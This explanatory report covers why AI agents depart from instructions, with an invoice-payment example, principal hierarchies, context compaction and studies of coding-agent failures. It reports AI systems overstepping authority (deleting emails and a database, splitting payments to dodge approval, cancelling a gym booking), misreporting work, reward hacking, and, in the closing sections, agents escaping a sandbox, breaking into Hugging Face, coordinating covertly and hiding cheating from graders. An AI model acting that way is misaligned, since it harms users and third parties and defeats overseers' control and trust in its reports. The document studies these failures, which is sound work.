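# Why AI agents depart from their instructions: misalignment, prompt injection, hallucination and tool-calling errors

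## How an AI agent receives instructions and acts on them

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over several steps by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending money. It uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot uses the same kind of model to write answers for people to read, but in an agent, other software carries out what the model writes, so a mistake can delete a file or send money to the wrong account.

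Agents sometimes do something other than what people asked. The reason may be an aim the model acquired in training (misalignment), a command an outsider placed in an email or a web page (prompt injection), a fact the model made up (hallucination) or a mistake in using a tool (a tool-calling error). All four act through the same loop, which the agent repeats until the task ends.

### The parts of an agent

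On its own, a model only turns text into text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how agents get past this limit. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each, and to use one it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the details. A payment might look like this:

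`pay(payee="Supplier", account="(number on file)", amount=4200.00, currency="EUR")`

That line is still only text. A second program, the harness, reads it, runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The harness is ordinary software that programmers wrote. It is about as predictable as any other business program, and much more predictable than the model.

The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next step, including standing instructions, the user's request, and earlier tool calls and their results. The model retains nothing of the task between steps, so the harness supplies the context again each time. The model can therefore use only what is in the context or what it learned during training. The context also has a maximum length. When a long session approaches that limit, many harnesses summarize the older text, and Zhong and colleagues point out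 that the summary can omit a user's instruction.

The last part is permissions, the limits that the harness enforces on tool calls. They are easy to confuse with instructions. Suppose a company wants a person to approve every payment above €1,000. It can write that instruction into the context, which makes the model more likely to ask first. Or it can have a programmer add a check to the harness that blocks every larger payment call until a person approves it, whatever the model wrote.

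Such a check is simple when the harness itself implements the tool, as with `pay`. But many agents also have a shell tool that lets the model run almost any command the computer accepts. Zhong and colleagues explain that the harness has two weaker options for this tool. It can filter commands by their wording, but differently worded commands can have the same effect. It can also run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits which files they can reach but doesn't protect the files inside it.

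### One invoice, step by step

A small firm might subscribe to a bookkeeping service that offers an agent, which runs on a model from one of the large AI companies. An employee could then ask the agent to pay a supplier's invoice of €4,200. Consumers can already delegate tasks of this kind. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports on a Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for their users.

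When all goes well, the context fills up in this order:

| Row | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions: pay only invoices that match a purchase order; ask first if the supplier's bank details have changed | The bookkeeping service |
| 2 | Descriptions of the tools for searching mail, looking up suppliers and paying | The service's programmers |
| 3 | A request to pay the supplier's invoice for €4,200 that arrived this week | The employee |
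| 4 | A tool call that searches the mailbox | The model |
| 5 | The supplier's email and invoice, with amount, due date and account number | The supplier |
| 6 | A tool call that looks up the supplier in the firm's records | The model |
| 7 | The record: the account number on file and a purchase order for €4,200 | The firm's staff, some time earlier |
| 8 | A tool call that pays €4,200 to that account | The model |
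| 9 | A confirmation with a reference number | The bank's software |
| 10 | A message to the employee that the payment has gone through | The model |

The loop runs four times here. On the first pass, the model receives rows 1 to 3 and produces row 4, and the harness runs the search and returns the result as row 5. On the second pass, the model receives rows 1 to 5, and so on. Between rows 8 and 9, the harness applies its permissions. The payment is above €1,000, so the harness shows the employee the request and waits. If the employee had refused, row 9 would have contained a notice of refusal, and the model would have had to continue from there. On the fourth pass, the model writes a message without a tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the task.

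In symbols, let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the tool call that the model writes and $o_t$ the result that the harness returns. Then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o_t,$$

where the plus sign means joining one text to the end of another. The model does not compute a single correct $a_t$ from $c_t$. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software that runs it usually draws one of them at random, with the likelier ones favoured. The same request can thus take a different course on a second run. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, count this instability among the features that set such agents apart from the human agents that the law has in mind.

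The employee wrote one of the ten rows. The supplier and the model each wrote much more, though the supplier has no authority to give the agent instructions.

### Whose instructions count

Economists and lawyers call a person who delegates a task a principal, and the one who carries it out an agent. An AI agent typically has three principals. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or puts it to work, and the user gives it a task. In the invoice case, these are the AI company, the bookkeeping service and the employee. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both developer and deployer of the agents it offers in ChatGPT.

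Principals can disagree, as when a service requires a check on changed bank details and an employee in a hurry tells the agent to skip it. Developers publish rules for such conflicts, and OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI uses "developer" for the businesses that build on its models, which this report calls deployers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, these businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

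The Spec turns this into a "chain of command". The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists its levels of authority, from the highest down:

1. Root: fundamental rules that no instruction can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets through messages of its own to the model.
3. Developer: instructions from the business that built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person who gives the task.
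5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to an implicit sign that someone wants something else.

That list describes the Spec as of December 2025; the earliest versions divided the levels differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. Under this hierarchy, the bookkeeping service's check outranks the employee's wish to skip it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a similar case in the new Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

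Ranking instructions settles conflicts between them, but often no instruction covers the point that matters. OpenAI says that the chain of command also covers these gaps, and that an agent should fill in details by itself while keeping control of its effects on the world. The October revision moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice, given how much users could already authorise.

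Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in 2026. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly sets out considerations for the model to weigh in reaching an overall judgement. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users. Their instructions carry weight in roughly that order, though the order is looser than OpenAI's because users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. The constitution also separates the parties whose instructions count from those whose interests count. The supplier is in the second group, so Claude should not take orders from the supplier but should not cheat it either.

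Anthropic and OpenAI agree on how models should treat text that arrives through documents and tools. Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instructions in such text as information, not as commands. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the same rule from the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, where it covered quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs. According to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version ranked untrusted text last, below the guidelines. The later list of five levels omits such text, which presumably still carries no authority of its own.

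Applying the rule takes more judgement than its wording suggests. The supplier's invoice is itself a kind of instruction to pay a given sum to a given account by a given date. The agent is supposed to act on it because the employee, by asking for the invoice to be paid, gave it some authority over the details. That authority surely covers the due date, but it does not extend to a request at the foot of the page to forward the firm's other invoices. The new account number on a changed invoice falls somewhere in between, which is presumably why OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask in that case.

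### How training produces the model

The harness labels each piece of text by its source and passes everything to the model as one long sequence. The model has learned to respond to the labels, but no code inside it enforces this order of priority. How reliably it follows the order depends on its training, which has two main stages.

In the first, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A model that does this well can continue an email, a contract or a computer program. This measure rewards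 likely text, which is often but not always true. It also doesn't reflect who is entitled to give instructions.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the outcome. If the task is to process a practice invoice, for example, the program might check whether the ledger shows €4,200 as paid. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour led to that entry, including behaviour that the designers did not think to check.

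Developers use their published rules in training to produce examples and grade responses. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude uses the constitution to critique and revise its own responses during training, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and rank responses. This training makes the model tend to behave as the document describes, but does not guarantee it. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen). The developer normally fixes the model's parameters when training ends. Tasks such as paying an invoice do not change them, so only the context differs from one task to the next.

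### Where a deviation can enter the loop

A deviation is behaviour that departs from what the agent's principals instructed, intended or authorised. One can first arise at row 3 of the table, before the agent has done anything. The employee didn't say what to do if two invoices for €4,200 arrived that week. Gabison and Xian argue that such gaps in instructions are unavoidable, because foreseeing every scenario would cost far too much. The agent has to fill them, and it may not choose what the employee would have chosen.

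The text in row 5 does not come from a principal, so it could contain a prompt injection. Compaction creates a different risk, because the model cannot follow the service's rule about changed bank details if a summary leaves it out.

Failures can also begin in the rows that the model writes. If reinforcement learning favoured getting invoices marked as paid over getting them right, row 8 may pay an invoice that matches no purchase order, which would be misalignment. If the account number in row 8 appears nowhere in the email or the records, the model has hallucinated it. The model may also have the right aim and facts but write the tool call incorrectly. For example, if the payment tool counts in cents and the model writes 4200, meaning euros, the supplier receives €42. OpenAI's new Spec groups these cases together as failures originating with GPT, its name for the model, whereas the previous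 version listed misaligned goals and execution errors separately. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, with good reason, since better tool descriptions might fix the mistake about cents but would not correct a misaligned goal.

The permission check between rows 8 and 9 can fail to stop a deviation, though it doesn't cause one. For instance, the employee might approve the payment without reading it. The model can also misreport the result afterwards. If the bank's software returns "pending" but the model reports "paid", the employee has no reason to check again.

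An error at any of these points also carries over into later steps. The harness adds whatever the model writes to the context and sends it back as input on the next pass. If the model puts a made-up account number into its lookup at row 6, that number is part of the context by row 8, with no label marking it as made up.

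## What counts as a deviation: instruction, intention and authority

An agent can pay the €4,200 invoice exactly as the employee asked and still defeat the employee's purpose. Perhaps half the goods never arrived and the firm disputes the bill, but the employee forgot to say so. Nothing in the request or the firm's records gives the agent a reason to wait.

Whether an agent has deviated therefore depends on the standard. The instruction is what a principal said, the intention is what the principal meant, and the authority is what the principal had allowed the agent to do. An agent can fail any one of these while meeting the other two:

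| What happens | Instruction | Intention | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee forgets to mention the dispute, and the agent pays | Met | Failed | Met |
| The employee mistypes the sum as €42,000; the agent requests approval for the €4,200 on the invoice and pays that | Failed | Met | Met |
| The agent splits the bill into five payments of €840, because a person must approve anything above €1,000 | Met | Met | Failed |

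All three are deviations, but they are not equally bad. Most employees would thank the agent for catching the mistyped sum. Splitting the payments is more serious, even though the supplier gets the right money on the right day. The firm set up its approval check to catch faulty payments, and an agent that avoids the check could let one through.

People seem to care about authority separately from results. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. Average success ratings were 4.30 or higher on four of the five tasks, yet participants felt what the paper calls "delegation regret" because the agent had acted without authorisation. This regret was strongest in the email task, where participants expected to approve the final step separately even if they had explicitly asked for the action. That task also had the lowest success rating (3.70), so lower quality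 may explain part of the discomfort. The planning task gives clearer evidence, because the schedule was useful but several participants still disliked finding that the agent had saved a file to their directory without telling them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) strictly limits an agent's authority to an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or using data) and the points at which it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London booked, and the agent first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Once both sides agree on a scope, "no exceptions apply", even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial steps, because they may then get used to approving everything.

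Authority is also different from access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent on a routine task deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Nobody had authorised the deletion. The agent was able to do it because it used an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed deletions.

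### Hard cases

An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that matters to the person who gave it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real session. A programmer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a web page. The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down, and the programmer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent's reading of the request was plausible, but it was still a deviation if the programmer had wanted page buttons all along. If the programmer had no preference until the scrolling page appeared, the agent did not depart from any intention, and the follow-up question is a new request. This second case is common in programming, where people often change direction after seeing what an agent produces, and it is hard for an observer to tell from the first.

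OpenAI wants the model to make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or to ask, and to lean towards caution where a misunderstanding could have irreversible costs. A simple inequality captures most of this. Let $p$ be the chance that the guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $q$ the cost of asking. Then the agent should ask when

$$pL > q.$$

Suppose two invoices for €4,200 arrived this week and nothing indicates which one the employee means, so $p$ is one half. If recovering a mistaken payment takes €100 of staff time, $L$ is €100 and guessing costs €50 on average, far more than asking a one-line question. When the agent is choosing a file name that anyone can change later, $L$ is close to zero and the agent should pick one without asking.

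Conflicts between principals are easier to resolve, at least in theory, because OpenAI's chain of command determines which instructions apply. Within one level, a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Behaviour counts as a deviation only if it departs from the instructions that still apply. In OpenAI's example, a tutoring service tells the model to give hints but no solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, and doing so is not a deviation even though the pupil will feel disobeyed.

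Conflicts between instructions of equal rank are harder to resolve. Suppose the firm's finance director tells the same agent on Monday to hold all payments to this supplier, and on Thursday the employee asks it to pay everything due. The later message might replace the earlier one, or the employee might not know about the hold. OpenAI tells the model to assume, where plausible, that earlier context still matters, which here means paying the other bills and asking about this supplier's.

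A refusal always departs from somebody's instruction. It is justified if a higher-ranking instruction requires it, as when an invoice matches no purchase order and the service forbids paying such invoices. A refusal without such a ground is a deviation, even if it is polite. When a refusal is justified, the agent must still say openly that it has not paid and take no further action. OpenAI bars its models from enforcing law or morality on their own initiative, so an agent that declined a suspicious invoice and then reported the supplier to the police would be deviating, even if its suspicion was correct.

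Sometimes the user asks for the wrong thing. If an employee types the wrong invoice number, an agent that pays that invoice follows the instruction but not the intention. OpenAI wants the model to watch for slips, such as a missing "not" or contradictory details, and to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. If the employee instead wants to pay for goods that they wrongly believe have arrived, an agent that pays does what the employee said and meant. The firm loses money, but the agent has not deviated. Otherwise, agents would be judged by what is best for the user instead of what the user meant, and every bad outcome would count as a deviation.

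Paying the disputed invoice therefore deviates from intention if the employee knew of the dispute and forgot to mention it, but not if the employee had never heard of it. The agent reads the same text and makes the same tool calls in both cases, so inspecting the agent alone cannot reveal the difference.

### Instructions that disappear in a long session

Unlike the agents in the cases so far, an agent in a long session may no longer have its instruction, because compaction, the summarizing of older text, can leave it out. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. Willison, a programmer who writes a blog on AI tools, quotes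 her explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that she lost more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

Yue's diagnosis is her own, but an experiment makes it credible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave a similar task and the same restriction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the restriction and 2 of the 25 where the restriction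 survived. Restating the restriction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete.

It is less clear how often compaction loses instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also inserted restrictions into long conversations and research sessions, and on average only 17% survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. The inserted restrictions mostly appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated text, and small open-weight models produced most of the summaries.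 The real sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and many of the constraints described the program the user wanted.

The 81% is less reassuring when broken down by type. Compaction lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that a prohibition is needed "only to continue correctly". An agent can also re-read its own files to see what it was building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

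Summaries also lose more rules as compaction is repeated. In a benchmark whose task came with three rules against cheating, the summary lacked about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the harness's prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have since had stronger successors. The agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why they began.

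The agent is unlikely to notice the gap by itself. Some harnesses tell the model that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation, but an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out.

An agent still deviates if it breaks an instruction that the harness dropped from its context, because the user never withdrew that instruction. But the failure reveals little about the model's aims, since a model that obeys every instruction in its context could still break one that is missing.

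### What programmers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Researchers can't observe intentions directly, so they need some outward sign of them. In the largest study of this kind, published in May 2026, Tang and colleagues used programmers' objections as that sign. They collected 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, some from chat histories that programmers had put online with their code and the rest from programmers who had agreed to public logging. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed almost half of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

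Tang and colleagues call all of these episodes "misalignment", whatever caused them. The word covers any visible breakdown between programmer and agent, so their totals say very little about how often training gives a model aims of its own. An episode could have more than one form, and the shares therefore add up to more than 100%:

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Changing cloud settings again after an earlier change had destroyed user data |
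| Misreading what the programmer wanted | 26.95% | Building infinite scroll instead of pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Declaring a feature complete just before it failed with a database error |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | Adding a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming old settings for errors in the current files |
| Doing more than the request | 10.20% | Changing a slide's format when asked why it looked that way |
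| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% | Using the syntax of a different command line |

The low share of malformed commands is partly due to the method. A failed command usually produces an error message at once, and in episodes with a logged resolution, agents corrected a fifth of these failures without help. Programmers presumably never noticed many others.

The episodes rarely did lasting damage. In 90.50%, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% harmed the project in a way that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to undo. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing a clear limit on its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. But the programmers did much to keep the damage low by watching and objecting, which someone who leaves an agent to work overnight cannot do. Only 9.33% of episodes have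 a resolution visible in the log, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. It corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Constraint violations and misreported work made up a growing share of those episodes, while the share involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers' training may reward working code, which a program can test, more than following instructions or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study didn't test it, and the mix of tools and users changed over the same months.

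The method's main weakness is that it counts only what users objected to. It records no episode if a programmer quietly fixed the code or never noticed the problem. The shares therefore describe complaints made during sessions, and obvious failures are bound to be over-represented. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts who share their logs.

### The failures that users expect to miss

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at complaints made after the event. Their study, from October 2026, started from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities. It counted a delegation failure wherever an agent handled a task in a way that departed from the user's expectations. Plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, did not count. The researchers found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into a taxonomy called MANDATE, which has 23 categories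 in seven groups:

| Group | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% |
| Not following instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresenting actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Overstepping authority, or asking when there is no need to | 15.7% |
| Flattery, undue confidence and similar social failings | 6.8% |
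| Exposing information | 2.5% |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

The largest category, at 15.4%, is agents that keep running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. This failure does not fit neatly into the three standards. The agent may break no instruction and still be on the right task, but hardly anyone who delegates a job means to authorise unlimited spending on it.

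Reddit posts are better evidence of which failures exist than of how common they are. To study how common they are, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to read five short scenarios each and say whether they had experienced the failure and how serious and noticeable they thought it was. The frequencies on Reddit did not correlate with these users' experiences. The users' unaided memories were no better a guide, since before seeing any scenarios they recalled failures from only 14 of the 23 categories, although every category had happened to at least one of them.

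Participants tended to rate failures as more severe when they thought them harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61 (−1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites). Participants gave the highest severity ratings to bypassing security controls and exposing information. Acting without permission and falsely reporting work as done were also among the failures they judged both serious and hard to catch.

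These are judgements about scenarios, however, and nobody measured how often users miss such failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than did those who had only imagined it, and as easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Only 1 of 14 raters had experienced an exposure of information, and 5 of 17 a bypassed security control. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because people imagine rare failures as both more severe and harder to notice. Even so, the correlation is a reason to be cautious about Tang and colleagues' finding that lasting damage is rare, because a study of objections would miss failures that nobody notices.

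The two studies seem to disagree about the trend, but they report shares of different totals. On Reddit, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while constraint violations made up a growing share of Tang and colleagues' episodes. Complaints about wasted time and money grew on Reddit over the same period, which pushes every other share down. Tang and colleagues did not count wasted resources as a separate form.

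Incident records offer a third view, though they are biased towards spectacular cases. For their November 2026 taxonomy, Wang, Zhu and colleagues went through two public databases and kept 695 incidents in which an interaction between people and a deployed agent had gone wrong. They use "agent" broadly, and about two thirds of the cases involve systems with little autonomy, including many chatbots. They distinguish 12 types of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, is boundary violation, in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, although the request authorised only a search.

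All 12 types occur at both low and high autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harm depends heavily on how much the agent is set up to do without human involvement and whether anyone can still undo the result. They argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task in a different set-up. A collection of news reports can't prove this because it doesn't compare the same model on the same task across set-ups, but the invoice case shows how it could happen. If an agent picks the wrong one of two invoices, the mistake is a brief annoyance when the employee sees the payment before it goes out, but it takes a week of emails to the bank to sort out once the money has been sent.

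### Causes outside the four named sources

Misalignment, prompt injection, hallucination and tool-calling errors do not explain all of these failures. Tang and colleagues attributed 15.36% of their episodes to an underspecified instruction and 4.30% to the agent failing to carry forward context, such as earlier constraints and decisions. An episode could have two causes, so together these account for at most a fifth of the total. Among the episodes in which the agent misunderstood what the programmer wanted, 44% began with a gap in the request.

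These shares are rough, because the model that assigned the causes agreed with human experts 72% of the time and could not establish a cause for 26.85% of episodes. The largest category, at 36.49%, is failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. This category describes what happened but not why. Some of those failures may come from training, and others from the model losing track of the instruction. The study has no category for prompt injection, and programmers could seldom have complained of one.

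Unclear instructions also overlap with the other sources of deviation. An agent that guesses when it ought to ask may have learned to do so because its training rewarded finished tasks and gave no credit for questions. In that case, both the unclear request and the learned habit contribute. OpenAI's 2025 list of risks uses the heading "misaligned goals" for misalignment itself, malicious text on a website and plain misunderstandings, such as when an agent is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

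The remaining cases are more varied. Some agents write bad code because the problem is too hard for them, and some repeat the same steps without making progress. Deployers carelessly give others more access than their tasks require, so a small mistake can delete a database.

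## Misalignment: when training gives the agent other aims

Misalignment here means a deviation that comes from what training made the model pursue. The word fits a failure only if all of these hold:

1. The agent had the instruction, so the relevant text was in its context when it acted.
2. It could have followed the instruction with the tools and abilities it had.
3. It did otherwise because of what training rewarded.

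Suppose the firm's records include a note that the €4,200 invoice is disputed, and the bookkeeping service has told the agent never to pay a disputed bill. In training, the developer scored the model on how many practice invoices it cleared. The agent reads the note but requests the payment anyway, and a busy employee approves it. The rule and the note were both in the agent's context, and it could have left the bill unpaid and told the employee why. If it requested the payment because clearing invoices had earned high scores in training, the failure is misalignment.

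Small changes to the story would change the diagnosis. If compaction had removed the service's rule, the agent would not have had the instruction. If the records had shown the dispute only as a status code that the model couldn't interpret, the agent could not have followed the rule.

The link to training is the hardest part to prove, because the log of a single task doesn't show it. Training records can show whether similar behaviour earned high scores and became more common. Outsiders rarely see those records, but they can compare how differently trained models behave on the same task. Without either kind of evidence, a failure like the PocketOS deletion proves little about the effect of training.

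An agent has an "aim", as the word is used here, if its actions tend towards the same result in varied situations, including when something blocks the usual route. It need not have wishes or feelings. Anthropic uses the narrower term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. In most of the failures that developers disclosed in 2026, however, the agents pursued the task they had been given by means that nobody had allowed.

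### How a score comes apart from the goal

The firm wants its bills handled correctly, but a grader that checks only whether the ledger shows an invoice as paid does not measure that. The grader's score is a proxy, a stand-in for a goal that is harder to check.

Suppose half the goods on the disputed invoice never arrived, so the firm owes only €2,100. If the agent pays in full, there is perhaps an even chance that the supplier refunds the €2,100 overpayment, so the expected loss is €1,050. Holding the payment and asking costs about €5 of staff time.

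| Action | Proxy score: invoices cleared | Expected result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 1 | −€1,050 |
| Hold and ask | 0 | −€5 |

The proxy ranks paying above asking, and the firm's interests rank them the other way round. Let $p$ be the probability that the model pays a disputed bill. Its average score on such bills is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

so training pushes $p$ towards 1. Nothing looks wrong on ordinary invoices, where paying is correct. If 2 of every 100 practice invoices are disputed, an agent that pays everything scores 100 and a careful one scores 98. A developer who looked only at the scores would pick the careless agent.

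Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Anthropic explains a closely related term, specification gaming, as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. It compares this to scientists publishing many weak papers because their careers depend on the count. OpenAI gives a recent example from its own training runs, in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, got access to the hidden program and copied it. The grader gave it a high score, and training reinforced what it had done.

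Developers can't punish every shortcut, because good programmers also look for shortcuts. OpenAI says this makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

Persistence has a similar origin. If a grader rewards only success, giving up earns zero, and any workaround that might succeed earns more on average. The effect is worst on tasks with no legitimate solution, because only workarounds can earn a reward. OpenAI unintentionally had tasks like this. In one, an agent had to set a post's "updated" time to a given value on a practice social media site that offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

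Overreach means doing more than was asked, or using access that nobody granted for the task. It can follow from persistence, and it also happens in everyday errands. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* describes a man, fourth on a gym's waiting list, who asked his agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent reported that the booking software let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and that it had tried this on the person in first place and couldn't put them back. The security firm Aikido recreated the set-up with invented gym members. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the agent got around the gym's limit on early bookings in nine of ten runs, and in two it also cancelled someone else's reservation. The repetition suggests a tendency, though it doesn't show which part of training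 produced it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began as a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

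Agents in several runs went looking for the answers instead. According to the reconstruction in OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production workers of Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator control of a server cluster there and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. Throughout, agents in separate runs shared passwords and tools on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

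Several safeguards failed. The sandbox relied on an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents found ways through it. Staff also had warnings. On 27 June, they traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over the package service. They repaired it and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

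OpenAI then searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. Cheating and probing the surrounding systems for unintended tools had both become more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but the rate of serious ones, such as those sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed had left a note for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

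Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed more reasoning also had more chance to probe the sandbox and find the board.

Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader by altering their outputs or message logs. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents described their attempts quite openly in their written reasoning, which suggests that they were aiming for a higher score rather than for secrecy in general.

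This case fits the definition of misalignment unusually well. The task was to build an attack on the software provided, which can't sensibly be read to include attacking another company's servers. Agents that couldn't solve a task could have stopped and said so. The strongest evidence is in the training records, which show that related behaviour earned rewards and became more frequent. OpenAI did not retrain the model without those rewards, so the records don't prove that the rewards caused the break-in, but few other cases have evidence this direct.

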